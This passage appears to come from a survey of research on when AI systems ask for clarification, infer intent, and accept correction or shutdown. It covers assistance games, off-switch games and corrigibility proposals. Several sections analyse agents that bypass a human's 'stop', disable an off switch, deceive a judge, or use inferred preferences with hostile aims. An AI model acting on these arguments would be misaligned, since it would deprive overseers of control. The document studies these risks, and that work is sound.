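Shaikh and colleagues also trained a model to forecast from a user's message whether trouble would follow. They used its most confident correct forecasts to build RIFTS, a test of about 1,700 real requests, only some of which call for a question. The models they tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 23% on average, below the 33% expected from chance. They were right 96% of the time when the request needed no question and 2% of the time when it did. A small Llama model reached 54% when a forecaster selected the requests it should ask about. This suggests that deciding when to ask is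 harder than composing the question, but similar forecasters had also picked the test requests, so the forecasts probably looked better than they would in ordinary use. The researchers suggest that models could decide when to ask by weighing their uncertainty, much as in the meeting example.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Sometimes a user supplies the missing details without being asked, and the model only has to take them into account. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. In one of their problems, a boy named Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours.

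In the piecemeal version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add his speed, the target of 60 and finally the melting. A model that answers as soon as it has the speed and the target will give three hours, and must abandon that answer when the user mentions the melting.

Laban and colleagues split 600 instructions in this way, covering six tasks such as writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each format, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. Performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces. When the models received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording caused little of the drop.

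The models could still do the tasks, but much less consistently, so the same model could solve a problem in one conversation and fail it in the next. Their score in a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between a good run and a bad one (the 10th percentile) more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100.

Reminders helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 when it received the full instruction at once, 59 when it received the instruction in pieces, and 65 when the user also repeated everything said so far at each turn. In the final version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) report that warning the models to expect incomplete instructions raised scores by about 1%.

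The researchers trace the losses to models that answer too early, build on their own wrong answers, neglect the middle of the conversation and write too much. Better questions would not have helped much, because a question could change which piece of information came next but not bring out more than one at a time. The models mostly failed at repair, holding on to a guess after the user had supplied the fact that contradicted it. Real users may give more information at once, but they also change their minds and give up, which the simulated user never did.

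### What has improved

Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%. The largest gains were in writing Python code, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. These models were far more capable than earlier ones at single requests but had improved only modestly on this test. Newer models have come out since.

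Training directly on the problem helps more. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trains a model to hold off answering while details are missing, and then to answer as it would have answered the complete request. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model's score on tasks delivered in pieces rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The model learned only from its own answers, so it already had the ability to solve many of the tasks it had been failing.

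Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found a similar gap between ability and behaviour in ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of their examples is "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given the questions to answer, they nearly always answered, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

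Two details weaken the claim that the models recognized ambiguity but failed to ask about it. Many of them also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent ability to detect ambiguity was a tendency to answer yes. The researchers had also told the models to answer, which discourages questions. Still, the models asked even less when they also received relevant Wikipedia passages, though a passage about one film supplies an answer without establishing which film the user meant.

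Users cannot yet count on fixing such errors themselves. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tests whether models correct their answers when a user points to a problem, and reports that their behaviour over several turns is unreliable.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

If judging single replies discourages questions, developers can instead judge where a reply leads. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do this by simulating the rest of the conversation. The user has a goal g, such as a finished article, that the model cannot see. For the model's reply m at turn j, the reward is

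$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[\,R(t_{1:j} \cup f \mid g)\,\big]$$

Here t₁:ⱼ is the conversation up to and including that reply, f is a possible continuation, and R scores the whole conversation. The average runs over the continuations that might follow. The score has three parts:

$$R = \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{engagement}$$

Task success is measured by comparing the final product with a reference, for instance by running the code. The second part penalizes the amount of text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), and λ sets the size of the penalty. A separate model rates how engaging the conversation was.

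Wu and colleagues calculate the reward by simulating the user with another model, which is given the user's goal and imitates the user's style. They sample a few continuations of each candidate reply, score them, and train the assistant to produce replies whose continuations score higher. Looking two turns ahead gave most of the benefit with a reasonable amount of computation.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One candidate reply supplies code that also converts the text to lower case and drops common words, which the user never requested. The other asks what the user needs. A judge that looks only at the immediate reply prefers the code. The question does better in the simulated continuations, because the user's answer leads to code that passes every test, while the first version remains wrong even after the user has corrected it.

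Wu and colleagues trained a small Llama model this way and compared it with the original model and with the original model instructed to ask questions. The document score below measures overlap with a target article.

| | Document score | Code that passes tests | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original with instructions to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
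| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The trained model's average relative gain over the model with instructions was 18.5%, but the absolute differences were two to four points, and the trained model still failed most of the code and maths problems. The tests also used a simulated user like the one in training.

A study with 201 people is better evidence. Each person wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of the three models, over at least eight turns. People who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original model, and spent 10.4% less time. They also spent 15.6% less time than people whose model was instructed to ask questions. These figures imply that the instructions made people about 6% slower than those who used the original model. One participant complained that the model with instructions "asked me the same questions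 over and over".

Even the trained model asked too much in some settings. On a set of questions unlike its training tasks, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original. But it gave a direct answer to only 72% of the clear ones, down from 90%. It gained 36.6 points on ambiguous questions and lost 18.1 on clear ones. If a needless question is as bad as a missing one, the training helps only where more than a third of all questions are ambiguous:

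$$36.6\,a > 18.1\,(1-a), \quad\text{so}\quad a > 0.33$$

CollabLLM learns to ask questions because they help complete the task, rather than from a drive to be understood for its own sake. One advantage of this approach is that the penalty for extra text discourages the model from continuing to ask. A developer who wanted to build in a lasting drive to be understood would need a similar limit.

### Feeling understood

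An assistant's questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering, and for the others it answered straight away. Two of the three answers each person saw broke a stated requirement. For example, one lock had to be in place within a week, but the assistant's plan took two weeks.

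People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied than the other group. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading the answer, compared with 81. They accepted more of the correct answers unchanged (76% compared with 61%), but also more of the faulty ones (52% compared with 39%). They were more likely to accept a faulty answer if the error fell within a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than if it lay elsewhere (43%). If the assistant had asked whether they would fit the lock themselves and then respected their choice, they were apparently less inclined to check the delivery date.

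The answers in the first group also matched people's preferences better, so some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. The difference in how often the two groups pointed out the planted error, 30% against 38%, was not statistically significant. Still, the simple rule for asking leaves out the increase in accepted faulty answers. Suppose that one answer in five contains an unrelated error, that each uncaught error counts as a loss of 1, and that people catch the error whenever they ask for a change. A question then adds 0.2 × 0.13, or about 0.03, to the expected loss. This is small compared with the benefit of settling a 60/40 doubt, but it outweighs the benefit of asking when the assistant is already 98% sure what the person wants.

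A con artist could use the same effect, since attentive questions might stop a victim from reading the contract. Grounding is as much a part of persuading people as of helping them. In the charity conversations that Shaikh's team used for simulations, people seeking donations asked follow-up questions in about 8% of their messages. Shaikh and colleagues warn that the same techniques could be used for political targeting, and that a system that asks many questions may draw out private information. Similarly, if a company replaced the user's goal in CollabLLM's reward with its own sales target, the simulated conversations would teach the model to ask whatever questions led to a sale.

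Grounding gives the other person a chance to object, as the dock worker can when the robot reaches slowly and waits. But it can only correct misunderstandings, so it would not stop a robot that understood her perfectly and wanted the crate for itself.

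## Inferring what a speaker wants from what is said

People settle most doubts about each other's meaning without asking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paul Grice* points out, someone who hears "Could you close the door?" usually closes it instead of answering "Yes".

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) explains how listeners infer what a speaker wants from what is said. Grice observed that conversation is usually a joint effort in which people expect one another to follow a cooperative principle: say what the shared purpose of the conversation calls for at that point. Speakers who follow it say enough but not too much, keep to what they have grounds to believe, stay relevant and speak clearly. A listener who assumes the speaker is following the principle can work out more than the words state. In Grice's example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at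 a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison seems out of place, so the listener looks for a reason to make it, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person who might steal.

### Which object Alice has

The alignment researcher John Wentworth turns this kind of reasoning into a calculation in *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*. Alice has a red circle, a red triangle or a blue square, and she wants Bob to know which. She can send only one of three messages: "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe". Both know the options, and Bob initially thinks the three objects are equally likely.

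Bob first takes the message literally. If X is the object, "M" the message and M the fact that it states, then

$$P_0(X \mid \text{"}M\text{"}) = \frac{P(M \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(M)}$$

"My object is round" leaves only the circle. "My object is red" leaves the circle and the triangle, with a probability of 1/2 each. "This is not a pipe" is true of all three objects, so each keeps a probability of 1/3.

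Bob also knows that Alice chose her message to make him as confident as possible in the right object. This assumption is the communication prior, and it gives him a second update:

$$P_1(X \mid \text{"}M\text{"}) \propto P\big(\text{"}M\text{" maximises } P_0(X \mid \cdot) \,\big|\, X\big)\; P_0(X \mid \text{"}M\text{"})$$

If Alice had the circle, her best message would be "My object is round", which makes a literal listener certain. If she had the triangle, it would be "My object is red", which gives the triangle a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. If she had the square, only "This is not a pipe" would be true. Each message is therefore the best choice for exactly one object.

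| Message | Taken literally (P₀) | As Alice's choice (P₁) |
|---|---|---|
| "My object is round" | circle 1 | circle 1 |
| "My object is red" | circle 1/2, triangle 1/2 | triangle 1 |
| "This is not a pipe" | circle 1/3, triangle 1/3, square 1/3 | square 1 |

Bob can repeat the step, now assuming that Alice also took P₁ into account. But her best message for each object is the same as before, so P₂ equals P₁ and further repetition changes nothing. In games with more possible messages, several codes can be stable in this way, and Alice and Bob have to arrive at the same one. Wentworth's procedure picks one by starting from literal meaning, which works if both of them start there.

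### Speakers who choose imperfectly

Wentworth's Bob assumes that Alice never picks a second-best message. The rational speech act model, which goes back to Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, relaxes this assumption. It has a literal listener L₀, a speaker S₁ who chooses words with that listener in mind, and a listener L₁ who reasons about the speaker. When all messages are equally easy to send,

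$$S_1(u \mid s) \propto L_0(s \mid u)^{\alpha}, \qquad L_1(s \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid s)\,P(s)$$

Here u is the message, s is what the speaker means, and α measures how reliably the speaker picks the best message. If α is 1, Alice calls the triangle red 3/5 of the time and the circle red 3/11 of the time. On hearing "My object is red", Bob then gives the triangle a probability of 11/16, or about 69%. If α is 4, that probability is about 93%, and it approaches Wentworth's answer as α grows.

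The difference matters when Alice is careless. If she has the circle and says it is red, Wentworth's Bob gives the circle a probability of zero, and no later evidence can raise it. A listener with α = 1 still gives it a 31% probability, so later evidence can change his mind. Wentworth recognises that people don't think through many levels of implication, and wants an AI to use a realistic model of how people choose their words.

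### Instructions and code as messages

Wentworth hopes that an AI with a roughly correct model of people could correct small errors in what they tell it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recalls a textbook example in which designers reward a vacuum robot for the act of cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. An AI that treated the reward as a message would infer that whoever wrote it probably wanted a clean floor. Similarly, because people mistype numbers more often than they need ten thousand chairs, the purchasing agent could infer that its principal had probably typed an extra zero.

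Wentworth extends this to the AI's own source code. An AI that could inspect and modify itself might notice that its program differed from what the programmers intended, and do what they intended instead. Developers would then only have to get the code and the model of the human close enough to right for the AI to correct the remaining errors. Wentworth uses the term "basin of convergence" for the set of starting points from which this works, and suggests using small models to find out how large the basin is and which errors can be corrected.

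But Wentworth writes that the idea "solves basically none of the core problems of alignment". Developers would still need a good enough model of a human and a way to point an AI at human values, which he considers the biggest obstacle. They would also need goals that survive when the AI builds its successors, and ideally tests or proofs that the components work. An AI that may reinterpret everything also has no fixed assumptions to rely on if it starts outside the basin.

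Another objection is that this approach starts by hard-coding a particular model of communication, which the AI may never get beyond. In principle, the AI could revise that model too by treating the code as a message, but it would have to use the faulty model to work out the revision. Wentworth largely accepts this objection and concedes that there is essentially no theory of how an AI would move beyond its initial model.

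### How well language models infer intentions

Language models learn from human text how to infer what a speaker implies, without an explicit formula. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested them on a party game in which a listener hears a clue and guesses a number on a scale, such as one from 0 (hot) to 100 (cold). When the clue was "early winter" and the number was 70, people's guesses averaged 76.3. The largest models guessed about as accurately as people did, and adding the rational speech act calculation did not significantly improve their guesses. It did help models give clues.

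In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models revise their assumptions about a speaker. The models built structures from coloured blocks by following instructions that sometimes left out a colour or a number. The natural inference is that the missing detail matches the structure just built. One speaker, Pia, left out details only when this inference was correct. The inference was wrong for eight of the twelve incomplete instructions from another speaker, Lisa. After each attempt, the models saw what the speaker had wanted.

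With Pia, GPT-5.1 made the natural inference 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.8%. With Lisa, GPT-5.1 dropped to 79% and Gemini to 70%, while Claude stayed at 92.4%. GPT-5.1 and Gemini were also noticeably less confident with Lisa, while Claude was only slightly less confident.

In a second experiment, the models earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and could pay 5 to ask a question. Asking always led to the right detail, so it was worth 10 − 5 = 5 points. The natural inference was worth 10 points with Pia, but with Lisa it was worth

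$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 10 - \tfrac{2}{3}\times 10 \approx -3.3$$

A builder who has worked out what each speaker is like should therefore question Lisa and never Pia. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions. Gemini asked each speaker about twelve, and Claude asked Pia 8.5 on average and Lisa 9.5. These models could infer what a typical speaker meant, and some could tell that Lisa was not typical, but they hardly used this information when deciding whether to ask. This somewhat supports the worry about hard-coding, although the models learned their assumptions about speakers instead of having them written in. Newer models have since replaced all three.

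Unusual wishes are harder to infer. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave open models planning puzzles in which a user had stated only some of their goals. They had altered the goals at random, so knowing what people usually want was little help. The models also saw the plan that the user expected a robot to follow, which contained clues to the unstated goals. Qwen3.5-27B, generally the strongest model, found 44% to 75% of the unstated goals, depending on the type of puzzle. It named the complete set without adding any wrong ones in only 12% to 52% of cases.

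### Assistance games

None of this gives an AI a reason to act on the wishes it infers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues supply the reason separately, in what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward:

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

where s is the state of the world, a^H and a^R are the two players' actions, and θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. The robot's goal is fixed from the start, and it learns what achieving that goal involves. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should conclude that she wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

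Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so nobody has to add teaching or learning as a goal. In their example, a woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is from 0 to 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that θ was below 1/2 and make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items, and the robot's items are worth 4.1 more. The game has no channel for messages, so she communicates through her choice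 of what to make.

### The same inference with a hostile goal

The robot's inference and its motive are separate parts of this model, and a designer can change one without touching the other. Suppose the woman makes two staples and the robot concludes that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/2, with an average of 1/4. If b is the robot's belief about θ, a helpful robot and a hostile one choose

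$$a_{\text{helpful}} = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\,[R(a;\theta)], \qquad a_{\text{hostile}} = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\,[R(a;\theta)]$$

The helpful robot makes 90 staples, worth 67.5 to her on average. The hostile one makes 90 paperclips, worth 22.5. Without any information about θ, the helpful robot would make 50 of each, and the hostile one would make 90 of either.

| Average value to her of what the robot makes | Robot knows nothing about θ | Robot has seen her make two staples |
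|---|---|---|
| Helpful robot | 50 | 67.5 |
| Hostile robot | 45 | 22.5 |

Understanding her better makes the helpful robot more useful and the hostile one more harmful. She would stop teaching a robot she knew to be hostile, but both robots have a reason to watch her closely and ask good questions, so she may be unable to tell them apart until they act.

Grice similarly noted that two people mending a car can work together smoothly, each handing over just what the other needs, while each intends to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. Conversation needs some common immediate aim, but the speakers' ultimate aims may conflict.

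Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, like LaCroix, trace misalignment in AI to unequal information, because developers who could write down the right reward function could program it in. This argument assumes that developers can reliably give an AI the goal of serving someone. If training produces a different goal, better information about the person's wishes won't correct that goal. An assistance game therefore assumes the motive that a communicative drive is supposed to produce, but it explains why a robot with that motive would want to communicate. If such a robot is unsure of θ, it may also have a reason to let the human switch it off, which researchers study in the off-switch game.

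### When a robot reads too little or too much into an action

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how a well-meaning robot can still leave a person unable to get what she wants. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked one block on another, and each will add one more. The human, who moves first, wants one of two shapes. One shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top.

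Suppose the robot initially gives the first shape a probability of 0.2, and the human places her block at the side. A literal robot assumes that she is building as if she were alone. Someone who wanted the first shape would always start at the side, and someone who wanted the second would do so half the time. The probability of the first shape therefore rises to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

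The robot still thinks the second shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. She cannot prevent this, because starting on top would also lead to the second shape. A robot that treats her move as a message reasons that if she had wanted the second shape, she would have started on top to make that clear. It puts its block at the side and completes the first shape.

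Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this second robot corrigible because the human can steer it to either shape, whatever it believed beforehand. This sense of the word is much narrower than accepting shutdown, and the robot shares the human's goal throughout.

The second robot also depends more on its model of the human. If she wants the second shape but starts at the side without thinking about the robot, it will build the wrong one. With the probabilities above, the literal robot fails 20% of the time, whenever she wants the first shape. If a share q of people choose their moves to inform the robot and the rest build as if alone, the second robot fails with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × (1 − q), so it does better than the literal robot only if q is above one half. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier work raised this kind of objection, but reply that even when its model is inaccurate,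 such a robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control.

### Assistance games at scale

Finding the best strategies in an assistance game is hard because the robot has to plan while considering every goal the human might have. Earlier experiments mostly used around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a version of the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. The player and the assistant both earn a point for each block that brings the building closer to the plan and lose one for each that takes it further away.

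A standard reinforcement learning method failed because its early guesses about where to put blocks tended to be wrong, so it mostly learned to do very little. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the plan and the player's next actions. During training, the assistant uses these predictions to simulate the results of its options before choosing one. The researchers trained it with a simulated player based partly on recordings of five people.

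With that simulated player, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the player's block placements and removals from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3% and barely reduced the player's work. Real players rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The AssistanceZero assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

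How the assistant treats the player depends heavily on its reward. In one variation, Laidlaw and colleagues tried to make learning easier for the standard method by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the player from placing blocks so that it could place them itself. Predicting the player's plan would be just as useful to an assistant with that reward.

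In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) applied the same framework to language models without further training. Their system, REVOIR, keeps a list of guesses about what the user wants, estimates how well each possible action would serve each guess, and asks a question only when the answer is likely to improve the result enough to justify asking. In simulated cooking tasks, where simulated users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

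Laidlaw and colleagues also propose training language models on assistance games. One model would play a user with a task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would gain nothing by deceiving the user, because the judge would have the description of the user's task. But it would still gain by deceiving the judge, and a better understanding of the judge's criteria would make that easier.

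## Accepting correction, and from whom

A robot in an assistance game tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing for certain what they are. If she says "stop" just as it is about to act, it has to decide how much weight to give her message against its own plan. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) models this decision. The paper starts from the worry that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

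The robot in the game is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

### What "stop" tells the robot

Suppose the dock robot is thinking of shifting a stack of crates to make room. The move is worth 10 to the worker with probability 0.6. With probability 0.4 the stack contains glass, and the move is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. If the worker always makes the right choice, the robot's other two options are worth

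$$\text{acting} = 0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2, \qquad \text{deferring} = 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot trying to serve a human's interests never loses by deferring to her if she always chooses correctly, and that it gains whenever it thinks its action could be either harmful or useful. Deferring helps because she blocks the harmful action and allows the useful one.

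Real people make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability p, whether the move is good or bad, deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-p) - 0.4 \times 20\,p = 6 - 14p$$

This is still better than switching off as long as p is below 3/7, or about 0.43. If p were 0.5, her answer would be unrelated to whether the move was good, and deferring would be worth −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch to a lightning strike. A robot gains nothing by leaving its decision to chance, so in this model it obeys "stop" only because of the information the message carries.

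The message matters less as the robot grows more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the move is good | Acting at once | Deferring | Deferring is best if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14p | 0.43 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5p | 0.095 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1p | 0.02 |

Suppose a robot is 99% sure that going ahead is harmless, and the worker errs 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, hearing "stop" raises the robot's estimate of the chance of harm from 1% to about 16%. Going ahead still looks worth about 5 on average, so the robot does better to bypass her from the start.

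Sometimes that is the right result. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

A developer cannot solve the problem by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants becomes less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. They also point out that, in their model, the human's answer is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable its off switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

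### When each side sees only part of the situation

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an assistant has obtained some code to delete files from a woman's computer. She knows whether her operating system is the old version or the new one, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and both of them receive the same payoff if the code runs:

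| | Code for old version | Code for new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old version | 3 | −5 |
| She has the new version | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?" and can say nothing more. She refuses on the old version, where running unknown code has an average payoff of −1, and agrees on the new version, where the average is 2. The average payoff over the four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1.

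They do better if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. She answers as before, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75, the highest they can achieve. An assistant can therefore have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational human even though it wants exactly what she wants. Garber and colleagues explain that deferring is a form of communication here. Since the assistant asks only about new-version code, she can tell from being asked which version it has.

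The assistant has no reason to bypass her if it can tell her which version the code is for. She can then allow only the two matching combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4, or 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is among the best policies whenever an AI can report everything it has observed. By the same proof, never deferring is also among the best policies if the human can report everything she has observed.

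Partial communication can backfire. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the AI one extra message changes its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. Giving the human more information can also make the AI defer less. Extra information can even lower their shared payoff if the human ignores what she could infer from the AI's decision to ask. A well-meaning AI might therefore do better by keeping her less informed.

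The result about full reports is the strongest theoretical link between communication and corrigibility so far, because it shows that an AI has one less reason to act without people if it tells them everything relevant. But the result assumes that the AI and the human want the same thing, that asking has no downside, and that they interact only once.

### Evidence and authority

In all these games, the agent treats "stop" as evidence about what would be good for the human. That evidence is most easily outweighed when the agent is very sure of itself. This makes "stop" a poor off switch, since people need one most when a system is confidently wrong. A stop has authority if the agent complies even when it still believes that continuing would be better.

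The case of the robot that is 99% sure and the worker who errs 5% of the time shows the difference. By the robot's own estimate, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring 9.4, so deferring gives up about 0.3. Now suppose the robot is overconfident and such moves are good only 60% of the time. Acting at once then loses 2 on average, while deferring gains 5.3. Giving the worker authority therefore protects against overconfidence and sacrifices little when the robot is right to be sure. But an overconfident robot will still estimate that acting is better, so the developer has to build in the worker's authority.

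Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley that shows why this is hard. Under fairly standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent that cares only about the results of tampering with its shutdown switch, and not about the tampering itself, will prevent its own shutdown whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on. Thorstad offers his dog as a counterexample to the idea that such preferences determine what an agent will do. The dog would rather eat something he has found on a walk, but he drops it when asked, because being asked changes what he prefers to do. Several researchers have tried to give an AI something similar.

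### Correction as the only goal

Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would make corrigibility the agent's single goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an agent that aims only to empower its principal to understand, direct and correct it. The agent looks after itself because a broken tool is no use to the principal, but it shuts down on command because a tool that won't shut down is worse for the principal than a broken one.

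This goal leads the agent to communicate. In one example, the agent doesn't speak its principal's language and decides to learn so that the principal can correct it in words. It studies only when this won't be a distraction. Once it knows the basics, it offers to stop and to try to forget what it has learned, if learning was a mistake. In another example, it finds a refrigerator door open. It closes the door, because spoiled food cannot be restored, and tells the principal in case there was a reason for leaving it open. When told to maximise profits, the agent asks over what period and by what methods.

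This agent learns the protocol, checks its understanding and volunteers information because it wants to be correctable. Advocates of communicative responsiveness hope instead that an agent with a drive to communicate will come to accept correction. If Harms is right, developers should train agents to accept correction and expect much of the communication to follow.

Potham and Harms also suggest that corrigibility might reinforce itself. A mostly corrigible agent would help its principal find and fix the remaining flaws, so training would not have to be perfect. They propose experiments to test this but report none. The idea assumes that the agent is right about who its principal is. An agent that mistook an impostor for its principal would help the impostor strengthen that error.

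The most serious objection is that a principal may want something terrible. In one of the paper's training examples, the principal orders a pamphlet that calls the Holocaust a fiction. The agent refuses and offers accurate history instead. Potham and Harms label this behaviour incorrect because the agent is pursuing something other than its principal's power to correct it. To prevent misuse, they would vet principals and add technical limits that hold whatever the principal commands. But building those limits into the agent would give it a second goal, and limits imposed from outside would have to withstand a very capable agent whose principal had told it to get round them.

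### Deference ranked above the task

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the ordinary task as a goal but ranks it last of five. Deference comes first, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, and avoiding irreversible effects. The agent maximises a weighted sum:

$$U = \alpha_1 U_{\text{defer}} + \alpha_2 U_{\text{switch}} + \alpha_3 U_{\text{truth}} + \alpha_4 U_{\text{impact}} + \alpha_5 U_{\text{task}}$$

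Deferring scores +1 on the first objective and acting at once scores −1, so the agent gains 2α₁ by deferring. If B is the largest value, positive or negative, that the task can have, the weights must satisfy

$$2\alpha_1 > 2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5$$

The right-hand side is the most the agent could gain on truth, impact and task combined by not deferring, so the agent waits no matter how sure it is about the task. The robot that was 99% sure would announce its move, and the assistant with the code would ask every time. Nayebi proves this holds however the information is divided between the two parties.

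Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average, and that an agent can be beneficial without being corrigible. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume a vigilant human, who says "stop" whenever stopping looks better than going on. A worker who approves every request gets −2 from the risky crate move, the same as if the robot had never asked. Someone who receives hundreds of such requests a day is unlikely to consider each one carefully.

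The truth objective also gives the agent no reason to volunteer information. It penalises only false statements, so an agent that says nothing scores as well as one that reports everything. The agent's only reason to tell the worker what she needs to know is that it will help her make better decisions about the task, which is the lowest-ranked objective.

Nayebi shows that if an agent learns these objectives with small errors during training, the chance of a violation stays proportionally small, but this assumes a training method accurate enough to keep the errors small. If an attacker alters the agent, no general procedure can determine whether the altered version will ever disobey, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

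### Goals that permit their own updating

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) converts almost any goal into one under which an AI accepts updates, including shutdown. Suppose a robot can finish a job worth 10 by its own goal, but the worker will want to stop it partway through. The robot could disable its off switch beforehand, which would reduce its total by 1. With an ordinary goal it would do so, because it would end up with 9 instead of 0.

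Hudson's method first gives the robot a free way to refuse updates. Paying to disable the switch then makes no sense. The method next rewards every action as if the robot had refused, whether or not it actually did, and adds a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

| What the robot does | Original goal | Converted goal |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the job, refuses to stop | 10 | 10 |
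| Starts the job, stops when asked | 0 | 10.1 |
| Disables the switch, would refuse anyway | 9 | 9 |
| Disables the switch, would otherwise accept | 9 | 9.1 |

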